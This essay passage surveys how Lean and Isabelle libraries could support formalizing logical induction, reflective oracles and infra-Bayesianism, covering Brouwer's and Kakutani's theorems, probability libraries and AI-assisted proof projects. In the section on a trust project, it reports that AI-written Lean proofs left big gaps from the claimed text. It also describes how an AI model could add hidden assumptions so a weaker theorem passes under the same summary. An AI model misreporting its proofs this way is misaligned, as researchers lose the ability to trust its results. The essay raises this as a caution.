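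Such a price may not exist if the strategy is discontinuous. Suppose the trader buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price. Then f sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price is left unchanged.

Restricting traders to continuous strategies also deals with sentences that refer to their own price, such as a sentence that is true exactly if its price today is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and its shares are too cheap; otherwise it is false and they are too expensive. A trader with a sharp threshold would win at every price, but a continuous one must trade almost the same way just below 0.5 as just above it. If there is one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's price for the day's sentence converges to 0.5.

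For a single sentence, the intermediate value theorem guarantees a price p that f leaves unchanged. The difference f(p) − p is continuous, at least 0 when p is 0, and at most 0 when p is 1, so it equals 0 for some p in [0, 1].

### Many sentences at once

The market maker cannot set prices one at a time, because how many shares of one sentence a trader buys may depend on the price of another. For example, if sentence A has price p and sentence B has price q, a trader might buy q − 0.5 shares of A and 0.5 − p shares of B, where negative numbers again mean sales.

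If B's price q is 1, the trader keeps buying A, so A's price has to be 1. The trader then keeps selling B, so B's price has to be 0. That makes the trader sell A, so A's price has to fall to 0. The trader then buys B, so B's price has to return to 1, and the cycle starts again. Prices of 0.5 for both sentences would satisfy both conditions, but adjusting one price at a time never reaches them.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for any finite number of sentences. In its usual form, it applies to a non-empty region of finite-dimensional space that is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Every continuous map from such a region to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The possible prices of k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and the price adjustment f is a continuous map from this cube to itself.

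The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prices, so the market maker tries every list of fractions in turn until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The search always ends, because exact prices exist and fractions close enough to them also keep the trader's gain within this limit. The allowed gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the trader cannot exploit the market.

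### From one trader to all of them

The market maker can protect against any single trader, and the rest of the construction combines all efficient traders into one.

The construction starts with a list of efficient traders. No general method can decide whether a program always runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, each program may run for at most as many steps as its polynomial's value at n. If it has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade. The list therefore contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

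One trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's profits when their trades are added up, so a procedure called the budgeter first limits each trader's losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it scales down a trader's purchases and sales so that the trader cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a large enough budget never restricts it.

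The trading firm then adds up the trades of every trader on the list under every whole-number budget, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so all the budgeted traders together can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted versions does too. The others cannot lose enough to wipe out its profits, so the firm also exploits the market.

Each day, the final algorithm runs both procedures. The trading firm computes its combined strategy from the earlier prices, and the market maker then finds prices at which this strategy gains almost nothing. The firm's total gain stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. The algorithm is computable, but far too slow to use.

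### What is general and what is specific

| Ingredient | Use in the construction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive processes, traders, exploitation | State the criterion | Specific |
| Budgets and the trading firm | Combine all traders into one | Specific |
| Sentences and truth assignments | Determine the plausible worlds | General |
| Brouwer's theorem | Guarantees that suitable prices exist | General |
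| Rational approximation | Replaces exact prices by fractions | General |
| Computable enumeration | Lists the traders and the candidate prices | General |
| Efficient computation | Determines which traders count | General |

Two of the general ingredients have already been formalized. Mathlib and Isabelle, an older proof assistant with its own large library, both include a proof that fractions come arbitrarily close to every real number. Formalized Formal Logic, the project behind *Foundation*, covers propositional logic and arithmetic in Lean. Brouwer's theorem and the theory of computation need a closer look.

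### Brouwer's theorem in Lean and Isabelle

Isabelle has long had Brouwer's theorem. Robert Himmelmann translated it from John Harrison's version for HOL Light, another proof assistant, according to the file history of Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint*. The theorem is in Isabelle's main analysis library, so anyone working on logical induction in Isabelle could use it at once.

Tan (2023), in *Brouwer's fixed point theorem*, asked on the Lean community's forum whether Mathlib had the theorem. Another user answered that it didn't, but pointed to a complete proof by Brendan Seamas Murphy in a separate repository. In *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) wanted to port that proof to Lean 4 as a basis for game theory, but found that it no longer compiled.

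Murphy explained that his project was already behind the current Mathlib when he finished it and broke when updated. It also contained about ten thousand lines that, as Rothgang understood it, Murphy had copied from another large project to avoid depending on all of it. Mathlib's treatment of homology, the part of topology the proof relied on, had since changed completely. Two experienced contributors advised writing a new proof, using the old one as a detailed plan. So the theorem existed in Lean, but someone who needed it soon afterward could not use it.

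*Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem* (Lyu, 2025) announced a new Lean 4 proof of the theorem that avoids homology. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) describes the completed project, which has 4,768 lines and also proves that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Lyu and Li's proof begins with a theorem of Herbert Scarf's about finite sets, which one can picture as a building with finitely many rooms. Internal doors join two rooms, and outside doors lead into one. The doors that matter come in several types, and each type has exactly one outside door. A room with any doors of a given type has exactly two of them, unless it is a "colourful" room, which has exactly one. Suppose someone enters through the outside door of one type and always leaves a room by its other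 door of that type. They can never return to a room, so the walk must end in a colourful room. Lyu and Li prove this by counting doors, which also shows that the number of colourful rooms is odd.

They then apply Scarf's theorem to a simplex, the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Given a continuous map from the simplex to itself, they lay a grid over the simplex and label each grid point with a coordinate that the map does not decrease. Such a coordinate always exists, because the numbers add up to 1 before and after the map is applied. A colourful room is then a small cluster of grid points with a set of labels C, where every label in C occurs in the cluster and the points' coordinates outside C are all close to 0.

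As the grid gets finer, a sequence of these clusters shrinks to a single point z. The coordinates of z outside C are 0, so those in C add up to 1. The map does not decrease any coordinate in C, and it cannot increase any either, because the coordinates must still add up to 1. The map therefore leaves z fixed.

The market maker works with a cube of prices rather than a simplex, but Lyu and Li also prove the theorem for products of simplices, which they need for games with several players. A price p corresponds to the point (p, 1 − p) in the simplex with n = 2, so the prices of k sentences correspond to a point in a product of k such simplices. Their theorem therefore seems to cover everything logical induction needs from Brouwer's theorem. An alignment project might need even less, because the market maker only uses approximate prices, which a fine enough grid would provide without taking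 the final limit.

Mathlib is behind these separate projects. According to Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, an undated page in a collection of challenge problems, Mathlib has only Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that bring all points closer together by at least a fixed factor. The price adjustment need not bring points closer together in this way. Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* lists Brouwer's theorem as under way in pull request 36770, a proposed change to Mathlib.

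Getting the theorem into Mathlib would save a logical induction project from maintaining its own copy, and Murphy's experience suggests that this would help a lot. It would not save much new proof work, since Lyu and Li's version is public and fairly short. All the work on traders, budgets and the trading firm would remain. Alignment researchers also seem unlikely to have much effect on whether the theorem is added, because the people who wanted or proved it in Lean 4 were mostly thinking of game theory, and someone has already proposed adding it.

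### Computability and complexity

The theory of computation is probably the larger gap. Mathlib does cover what programs can compute with unlimited time. It has Turing machines, a standard class of computable functions, a universal program that can run all others, and a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. It also has a way to run a program under a limit, which helps with the list of traders.

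Proving in Lean that the final algorithm is computable would take more than writing it as a Lean function. Someone would also have to encode sentences, strategies and lists of prices as numbers, and show that every step, including the search for prices, belongs to Mathlib's class of computable functions.

Efficient computation is harder. Mathlib defines what it means for a Turing machine to compute a function in polynomial time, but as of 2025 the only function shown there to meet the definition was the one that returns its input unchanged. CSLib, a newer Lean library for computer science, is a natural place for more such results. Isabelle is further ahead. Its Archive of Formal Proofs contains the Cook–Levin theorem, a central result about problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the proof required showing that many particular Turing machines run in polynomial time.

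The existence proof requires little reasoning about efficiency, because it lists the traders by stopping each program after a set number of steps. The properties that make logical inductors interesting are harder to formalize. The proof of each property describes a trader that would exploit a market without it, and has to show that this trader is efficient. On paper this takes a sentence or two. In the proof that prices converge, for example, 3n + 2 equations define the trader's first n strategies, and one can write these equations down in polynomial time. In Lean, someone would have to prove that an actual program does this in polynomial time, and do the same for the traders in dozens of other theorems.

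A good library for polynomial-time computation would turn most of these into routine steps. Cryptographers and complexity theorists would use it too, so it is a better example of general work that alignment researchers might want to support than Brouwer's theorem is. But it could be a large project, and Rothgang gives computability as an example of a subject that may not fit into Mathlib.

An alignment project could postpone the problem by proving a more abstract theorem, that for every sequence of traders there is a market that none of them exploits. The construction with budgets and Brouwer's theorem works for any such sequence, regardless of how the traders are computed. Many of the properties should then hold whenever the sequence contains the traders used in their proofs. But this market need not be computable, and the original theory is interesting largely because a computer could in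 principle run its reasoner.

Formalizing logical induction would also require choices that the theory leaves open. Polynomial time is one reasonable meaning of "efficient", and a stricter limit would give a faster market that learns less. The set of formulas that traders may use is also somewhat arbitrary. Work on general libraries cannot settle these choices, and few people outside alignment have a reason to make them.

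### Reflective oracles and Kakutani's theorem

Reflective oracles, another part of agent foundations, also depend on a fixed-point theorem. They let programs reason about programs that reason about them. A query to the oracle asks whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. M may itself query the oracle. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

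The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that probability the rules allow any answer.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists. It describes an oracle by two functions, one giving the probability of each answer and the other the probability that each program outputs 1. The rules then determine which values may come next. When a probability is exactly p, they allow a whole range of answers instead of a single next value, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which covers maps that send each point to a non-empty, closed and convex set of points. Under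 a continuity condition, it guarantees that some point belongs to its own set. Here, such a point is a reflective oracle.

There are infinitely many programs, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) simplifies the proof by requiring correct answers to all questions, whereas the original allowed any chosen set of questions. The simplified proof still relies on the same theorem.

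An important application concerns agents like AIXI that learn about each other. Such an agent can only learn what its true environment is if it gives that environment positive probability from the start. An environment that contains another AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not among AIXI's hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle to define a class of environments that includes those containing other agents that reason about the same class. Each agent can then have the true environment among its hypotheses, even if the other agents are equally powerful.

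Mathlib lacks Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, on which all this depends. Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, another undated challenge page, reports that a search for Kakutani's name in Mathlib finds only a different theorem. It is unclear whether Isabelle has Kakutani's theorem. The usual proof approximates the set-valued map by continuous functions, uses Brouwer's theorem to find a fixed point of each, and takes a limit. Once Mathlib has Brouwer's theorem, Kakutani's should be a moderate step further.

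However, the challenge covers only finite dimensions, so solving it would not directly provide what the published proofs use. Infinite-dimensional results seem further away. Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to infinite dimensions, and Lean's page on it reports no formalization in Mathlib and no proposal to add one.

There is probably a way around this. For a finite set of questions, only finitely many probabilities are unknown, so the finite-dimensional theorem should give an oracle that answers those questions correctly. One could do this for larger and larger sets of questions and take a limit of the oracles. Someone familiar with reflective oracles would have to check that the limit still satisfies the rules. They would also still have to formalize programs that consult an oracle, and the multi-agent theory built on them.

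### Claude checks theorems about trust

A single web search found no Lean formalization of logical induction, which is weak evidence that none exists. Some Lean code on the subject does exist. *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 forum post, describes a project on trust between logical inductors in which the author asks Claude to check everything in Lean. The author's collaborator is Anson Berns, presumably the A. M. Berns who formalized modal agents.

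The project uses logical induction to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and AI systems that improve over time. This lets the two researchers ask when people would be justified in trusting an AI. The author has translated existing results on when to defer to another's judgment into the setting of logical induction, which gives an abstract criterion of trustworthiness. Berns has mostly looked for proposals that fail this criterion, while the author has mostly looked for proposals that meet it.

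After two months, the author had read neither the Lean proofs nor the theorem statements. Instead, the author asked AI models whether the Lean code established the claims in the English and mathematical text, and studied the proofs in the text as one would in an ordinary paper. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work, and GPT-5.5 gave a second opinion. Several times, this method revealed big gaps between the text's claims and what Lean had verified, and the author expects there are more.

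The post doesn't describe these gaps, but the theorem that a logical inductor trusts its future self shows how easily one could arise. In simplified form, for any sentence φ and any probability p:

E_now[φ · Ind(P_later(φ) > p)] ≳ p · E_now[Ind(P_later(φ) > p)]

E_now is the inductor's present expectation, with φ counting as 1 if true and 0 if false. Ind is 0 if the later probability of φ is not above p, then rises continuously to 1 as that probability becomes clearly greater than p. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes over time". Roughly, given that its later probability for φ will be above p, the inductor's present probability for φ should be at least about p.

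The inequality can fail if Ind is replaced by a sharp test that is 1 when the later probability is at least p and 0 otherwise. Let p be 0.5, and let φ be the sentence that its own later probability will be below 0.5. Whenever the later probability passes the test, φ is false, so the left side is 0. But the inductor assigns a probability of about 0.5 to the test being passed, so the right side is about 0.25.

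An AI model could prove the sharp version only by adding an assumption that excludes sentences like φ. Lean would then accept a theorem that covers fewer cases than the original. The English summary, that a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs, would fit both theorems, so someone who read only the summary could not tell them apart. Another AI model might not point out the difference. The author warns about this kind of problem, in which added assumptions make an argument work.

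Reading the Lean statements would help with this, but Lean cannot show whether the mathematics is a good model of trust between people and AI systems. The author lists several ways it may not be. For example, the model leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies and rests on naive assumptions about decisions. The author was therefore writing out the results by hand, which had taken a couple of weeks and would take at least a couple more. The author could not say with confidence that the whole process was faster than doing the research the old way.

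The project is some evidence that people in alignment theory want formalization, though it involves only two people. They would probably benefit most from a shared Lean definition of a logical inductor that experts had read and tested, because readers of each new theorem about trust would not have to check the definition again.

The researchers can prove theorems about trust without Brouwer's theorem by taking a logical inductor as given. They would still benefit from a formal proof that logical inductors exist. A small mistake in the Lean definition could make it impossible for any market to satisfy, and every theorem about all logical inductors would then be vacuously true. An existence proof, which does need Brouwer's theorem, would rule this out.

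## Infra-Bayesianism and the probability libraries

A logical inductor gives each statement a single probability, whereas infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, considers the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Its proofs use probability theory and topology, which Mathlib covers much better than efficient computation. Since 2025, people interested in statistics and machine learning have published large Lean libraries on related subjects, so much of the general mathematics this theory needs may already be formalized.

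### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads has an expected value between 0.3 and 0.6, so its worst-case expected value is 0.3. A bet that pays 1 on tails has a worst-case expected value of 0.4, because the chance of tails is at least 0.4.

No single probability gives both of these values. If the chance of heads were 0.3, the bet on tails would be worth 0.7. The two bets together always pay 1, so the pair is worth 1, although the separate values add to 0.7. An agent that judges each purchase by its worst-case expected value would refuse to pay 0.45 for either bet alone, but would pay 0.9 for both.

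The theory's basic object is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is closed and convex. A closed set includes its limits, here the endpoints 0.3 and 0.6, so some distribution in the set gives the worst case. A convex set includes all mixtures of its members. If 0.3 and 0.6 are possible, so is 0.45, since someone might toss a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to use. Adding mixtures never changes a worst-case value, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the values under its parts.

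A credal set of coin biases between 0.3 and 0.6 represents having no opinion within that range, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. This differs from holding an opinion with little confidence. An agent that considers every bias in the range equally likely has a definite probability of 0.45 for heads on the next toss, and would pay up to 0.45 for a bet that pays 1 on heads.

### Learning when no hypothesis is true

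The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, describes the theory as reinforcement learning for cases where the truth may not be among them.

A Bayesian agent can lose money betting on the coin if its hypotheses exclude the true chance of heads. Suppose it considers only 0.3 and 0.6, and the true chance is 0.4. After many tosses, it becomes almost certain of 0.3, which fits the results better, and values a bet on tails at nearly 0.7. If it pays 0.65 for the bet, which is worth only 0.6, it loses 0.05 per toss on average, and more data makes it more confident in 0.3. An agent with the credal set from 0.3 to 0.6 would pay at most 0.4 for the same bet, so it would not lose money on average.

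An agent that is part of the world it models cannot ensure that the truth is among its hypotheses by adding more of them, as one could for a coin. Reflective oracles are one way to keep the truth among the hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism instead allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world, such as the range within which some frequency stays, so the truth only has to be compatible with the hypothesis.

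The caution behind this guarantee makes the agent turn down some good bets. In the example, it would refuse to pay 0.5 for a bet on tails that is really worth 0.6. An agent with very wide credal sets would have a guarantee in almost any world but would hardly ever act on an opportunity.

### One proof, step by step

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, develops most of the theory for credal sets. An agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation. A policy maps the history so far to the next action, and an environment gives the probability of each observation. Together, they determine a probability distribution over infinite histories.

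A hypothesis in this theory is a causal law, which assigns a credal set to each policy. The set contains the distributions that the policy would produce in the environments the hypothesis allows. The agent judges a policy by its expected loss in the worst of these environments.

One of the basic theorems states that, for every causal law, some policy has the smallest worst-case loss. If none did, policies might get better and better with no best one, and a definition of an optimal policy might apply to nothing. The proof goes as follows.

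1. Define the distance between two different histories as γᵗ, where t is the first step at which they differ and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1/2, two histories that first differ at step 10 are about 0.001 apart. With finitely many actions and observations, this makes the set of histories compact, meaning that every sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to some history.
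2. Define the distance between two distributions with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. Consider all functions on histories whose values lie between −1 and 1 and never differ by more than the distance between the histories. The metric is the largest difference between the expected values that the two distributions give to any such function. Distributions converge in this metric exactly when they converge in the weak topology, which means that the expected value of every continuous function converges.
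3. Define the distance between two credal sets with the Hausdorff metric. It is the smallest r such that every distribution in either set has one in the other set at a distance of at most r.
4. Take two policies that make the same choices for the first T steps. In any given environment, they produce distributions that agree about those steps. Histories with the same first T steps are at most γᵀ apart, so none of the functions from step 2 can differ by more than γᵀ between them. The two distributions are therefore at most γᵀ apart, and so are the two credal sets.
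5. If the loss depends continuously on the history, the worst-case expected loss therefore depends continuously on the policy.
6. The set of policies is compact too, and a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum. A policy at which the worst-case loss reaches its minimum is a best policy.

Step 4 needs a bound that holds across all environments, because a causal law may allow infinitely many. If the two distributions only approached each other in each environment separately, they could do so ever more slowly from one environment to the next, and the credal sets might not converge. The bound γᵀ is the same for every environment, so it is sufficient. A proof on paper could easily leave this detail out, but a Lean proof that the credal sets converge would have to include it.

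The set of policies also needs an exact definition. A policy has to choose an action only after histories that its own earlier choices allow. Two complete tables of choices that differ only after other histories describe the same policy, so the set of policies is a quotient of the set of tables. The published text calls it a subset of the set of tables, and a reader pointed out the mistake in the comments. The mistake is harmless because the set is compact either way, but someone writing the definition in Lean would have had to settle the question at the start.

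### What Mathlib already has

Only the causal laws and the losses based on them are specific to the theory. The rest is general mathematics, and Mathlib has nearly all of it.

| Ingredient | In Mathlib? |
|---|---|
| Compactness of infinite products, minima on compact sets | Yes |
| Metric on infinite sequences | Yes, with γ = 1/2 |
| Distributions over infinite histories | Yes |
| Weak topology on probability measures | Yes |
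| Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric | Apparently not |
| Hausdorff metric | Yes |
| Causal laws, worst-case loss and regret | No |

The one general gap is in optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. Morrison reports in *Monge–Kantorovich existence theorem*, another of Lean's undated challenge pages, that Mathlib has weak convergence and the related compactness results, but no dedicated theory of couplings, the joint distributions that describe such moves. A duality theorem shows that the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance equals the smallest average distance that probability must move. The proof above does not need this theorem because it defines the distance through functions, and an infra-Bayesian project could use the same definition in Lean.

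It could also use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which is in Mathlib. This is the smallest r such that the probability of any event under either distribution is at most r more than the other distribution's probability of landing within r of that event. If heads and tails are points 0.1 apart, for example, coins with chances of heads of 0.3 and 0.6 are 0.03 apart in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric and 0.1 apart in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. But both metrics produce the weak topology here, and step 4 works with either, with the same bound γᵀ.

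Isabelle also has this part of the theory. *The Lévy-Prokhorov Metric* (Hirata 2024) formalizes weak convergence, the proof that this metric induces the weak topology, and Prokhorov's theorem on compactness.

Someone who knows Mathlib well could therefore probably formalize the existence of a best policy without first doing much general work. This is a better starting position than for logical induction. It also means that extending Mathlib's probability theory for the sake of infra-Bayesianism would not remove the main obstacle, at least for the basic theorems.

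### Nobody seems to have formalized the theory

A web search found no formalization of infra-Bayesianism in any proof assistant. The closest Lean project it found was *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain*, which concerns programs that make both random choices and choices with no known probabilities. It represents a program's possible outcomes by a non-empty, closed and convex set of distributions, which is nearly a credal set, and also requires the set to be closed upwards in a certain order. The library defines how to run one such program after another, and infra-Bayesianism needs a similar operation to combine uncertain steps. The project is meant to give programs a precise meaning, so it has no policies, losses or learning.

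Some of the theory's definitions are still unsettled. An agent usually has several causal laws as hypotheses, and a definition of regret has to combine how far the agent falls short of the best policy under each law. The definition can average over the laws with an ordinary prior, take the worst case over all laws, or use a set of priors. The last option includes the other two as special cases, so a Lean library would do well to start with it, but the learning theorem in the introductory posts uses an ordinary prior. Some names have also changed. Causal laws used to be called belief functions, and credal sets used to be called crisp infradistributions.

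The series also covers material with no counterpart in standard probability. It generalizes credal sets further to model problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's payoff depends on what a reliable predictor expected it to choose. The series argues from examples that infra-Bayesian agents choose well where the two standard decision theories, evidential and causal, fail. A theorem links the best policy in the model to the best policy in the original problem, under a condition called pseudocausality. People outside alignment have little reason to formalize this material or to check whether the condition is sensible.

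### Probability in Mathlib

Much of Mathlib's probability theory uses Markov kernels. A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution to each input. For example, a kernel could give the probabilities of tomorrow's weather for each kind of weather today. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes how Mathlib uses kernels to define conditional distributions, independence, and a Bayesian's updated beliefs. A central result is the disintegration theorem, which splits the joint distribution of two quantities into a distribution for the first and a kernel that gives the distribution of the second for each value of the first.

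Policies and environments are kernels whose input is the history so far. The infra-Bayesian version, an infrakernel, assigns a credal set to each input instead of a single distribution. Mathlib's treatment of kernels would be a useful model for formalizing infrakernels, but a project would still have to reprove every property that depends on having a single distribution.

*A formalization of Doob's martingale convergence theorems in mathlib* (2023) introduced Mathlib's theory of martingales. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Doob's theorems give conditions under which a martingale converges to a limit. To prove them, the project also developed conditional expectation, stopping times and the basic theory of random processes in Mathlib.

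The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a more recent addition, provides the distributions over infinite histories. Given a starting distribution and a kernel for each step, it produces a distribution over infinite sequences that has the right probabilities for every finite beginning. Listing the probability of each infinite sequence would not define this distribution, because there are uncountably many sequences and each usually has probability 0.

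Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, provides an independent test of these tools. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to prove in Lean that two classic learning methods converge. One is Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects one estimate after every step. The paper proves that these estimates converge to the right values with probability 1. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the corrections shrink at a certain rate. It also assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy under which it keeps returning to every state and action, without a fixed period.

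The most laborious step was proving a formula that most people would write down without a proof. For a process with finitely many states, the expected value of a quantity n steps from now is the sum, over all states, of the probability of reaching that state in n steps times the quantity's value there. The proof took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, by requiring it to have the correct average over every event that one could already have observed. Its Ionescu-Tulcea theorem covers kernels that depend on the whole history, so Zhang also had to work through the construction and simplify it for a process that depends only on its present state.

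An infra-Bayesian project would benefit from the general version, since its environments may depend on the whole history. But its developers would run into the same trouble with conditional expectation as soon as they considered what an agent should do after a particular history. A few convenient lemmas about conditional expectation would probably help them more than another famous theorem. According to Zhang, the developers of FoML, a Lean library on learning from examples, wrote a special proof to avoid conditional expectation.

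Gaps in Mathlib also limited what Zhang proved. Most convergence proofs for such methods compare the learning process with a differential equation, but Mathlib has very little of the theory this requires. Zhang therefore chose a less general approach, which works only if the size of the corrections falls like 1/tᵛ with v between 2/3 and 1.

Zhang's reason for formalizing this theory also weakens the assumption that standard results are correct. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose erratum indicates that a major result was entirely wrong, and a standard textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Infra-Bayesian proofs involve similar details and have had far fewer readers.

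### Four libraries outside Mathlib

| Project | Lines of Lean | How people made it |
|---|---|---|
| Freer's proofs of de Finetti's theorem | 43,500 | One person with Claude and GPT models, in just under three months |
| *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* | 21,522 | AI proof search under human guidance |
| FormalSLT | 20,080 | AI agents, with automatic checks on every change |
| Zhang's reinforcement-learning library | About 10,000 | One person with help from chatbots, in three months part-time |

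The largest of these projects concerns de Finetti's theorem, which justifies much of ordinary Bayesian statistics. A sequence of coin tosses is exchangeable if the order of the results does not affect their probability, so that HHT, HTH and THH are equally likely. The theorem says that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a coin at random from a collection with various biases, then tossed that coin forever. Someone who considers the order irrelevant therefore reasons as if they had a prior over biases, which a credal set does not require.

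In *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, Freer (2026) announced a project with 667 theorems and lemmas that proves the theorem in three ways. One proof uses martingales that run backwards in time, another uses elementary estimates of averages, and the third uses ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages. Each proof required filling significant gaps in Mathlib. For example, the documentation page *Martingale Convergence for De Finetti* shows that Mathlib already had Lévy's upward theorem, which says that an estimate converges as information accumulates. Freer had to build the theory for the downward version, in which information is steadily lost. Reversing time is not enough to obtain it, because a loss of information that never ends has no last moment to start from.

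*Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) describes a practical benefit of proving one theorem three ways, even though two of the proofs cover only sequences of real numbers with finite variance. All three proofs had to produce the same intermediate result before a shared final step, so each provided a check on the others while AI models were writing much of the code. Lean already guarantees that each proof is valid, so the check was mainly on whether the intermediate result was stated correctly. A mistake in the statement would probably have made it useless to at least one of the three proofs.

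The other two large libraries concern learning from examples. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains a proof of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. According to this theorem, a learner can learn a class of yes-or-no rules from random examples if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Its project page also reports a correction to a 2024 result by Krapp and Wirth, found while working out which sets are measurable. If the correction is right, formalization has revealed a mistake in the general theory of learning as well.

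FormalSLT covers statistical bounds on how well a rule that fits a set of examples will do on new ones. *From Agents to Axioms*, the paper about it, describes how AI agents submitted each change as a pull request. The project accepted a change only if the library compiled, the code passed automatic checks for bad practices, and the proofs passed an audit of the axioms they used. None of these checks covers statement fidelity. During a run of 61 hours and 39 minutes in May 2026, the agents opened 67 pull requests and the project merged 60.

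### What infra-Bayesianism could reuse

Zhang's definitions of finite decision processes are a natural place to start. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* replaces these probabilities with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. This lets an agent group many detailed states into one coarse state and still have guarantees. The convergence proof for Q-learning would not carry over directly, because it assumes the environment has a single true distribution over next states for each state and action.

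A more basic result should carry over easily. If an agent discounts future rewards, some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. The usual proof repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. Because of the discount, each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the estimates converge to a unique limit. Taking the worst case over a credal set cannot increase that distance, so the same argument works.

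Freer's library contains general material on conditional expectation, conditional independence and spaces of infinite sequences, as its project page, *Exchangeability*, shows. Some of this may help with reasoning about histories. FormalSLT includes Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that a martingale with bounded steps strays far from its starting value. Proofs of bounds on an agent's regret often use this inequality, and the introductory series lists several regret bounds for decision processes with credal sets.

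The learning-theory libraries would probably help less than their size suggests. They mostly cover learners that classify or predict, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent changes what it will observe by acting on its environment. Version 0.1 of FormalSLT also lacks a general treatment of the largest value over an infinite class, and a worst case over a credal set usually involves infinitely many distributions.

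Someone who wanted to use all of these libraries together would first have to bring them to the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. If they needed only a few lemmas, it may be easier to copy the proofs or ask an AI model to write new ones.

### The same theorem twice

The Robbins–Siegmund theorem is a standard tool for proving that noisy learning methods converge. At least two of the new Lean projects contain their own proof of it.

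Let z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on be random quantities that are never negative, such as the squared error of an estimate after each step. In slightly simplified form, the theorem assumes that

E[zₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ zₙ + bₙ − cₙ

Here bₙ is the most that noise can add on average, and cₙ is the progress made in step n. Both are nonnegative. If the sum of the bₙ is finite, then with probability 1 the error zₙ converges and the sum of the cₙ is finite.

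Zhang formalized a special case with step sizes Tₙ and a constant C:

E[zₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 − Tₙ)zₙ + CTₙ²

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, but their squares must have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The theorem then applies with bₙ = CTₙ² and cₙ = Tₙzₙ, so the error converges and the sum of the Tₙzₙ is finite. The error must converge to 0, because if it converged to anything above 0, the infinite sum of the step sizes would make the sum of the Tₙzₙ infinite too.

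Zhang's paper dates from November 2025. On 6 January 2026, *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning* (GasStationManager, 2026) announced *ArtificialTheorems*, a Lean library that also includes the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. GasStationManager, who posts under that name on the Lean community's forum, needed the theorem for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

The second proof was probably independent. GasStationManager had never heard of the theorem before this project, and used AI to prove a result outside their expertise. A few hours after the announcement, they mentioned Zhang's library as a related project in the same discussion. It is unclear from the discussion whether they knew of the library while working on their proof, or whether they knew that it contained the same theorem.

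Zhang's special case requires progress in proportion to the remaining error, which gradient descent does not always make. Someone working on gradient descent might therefore need the general theorem even if they had Zhang's library. Reviewers of a shared library would probably have asked for the general theorem from the start, and Zhang's case would follow from it in a few lines.

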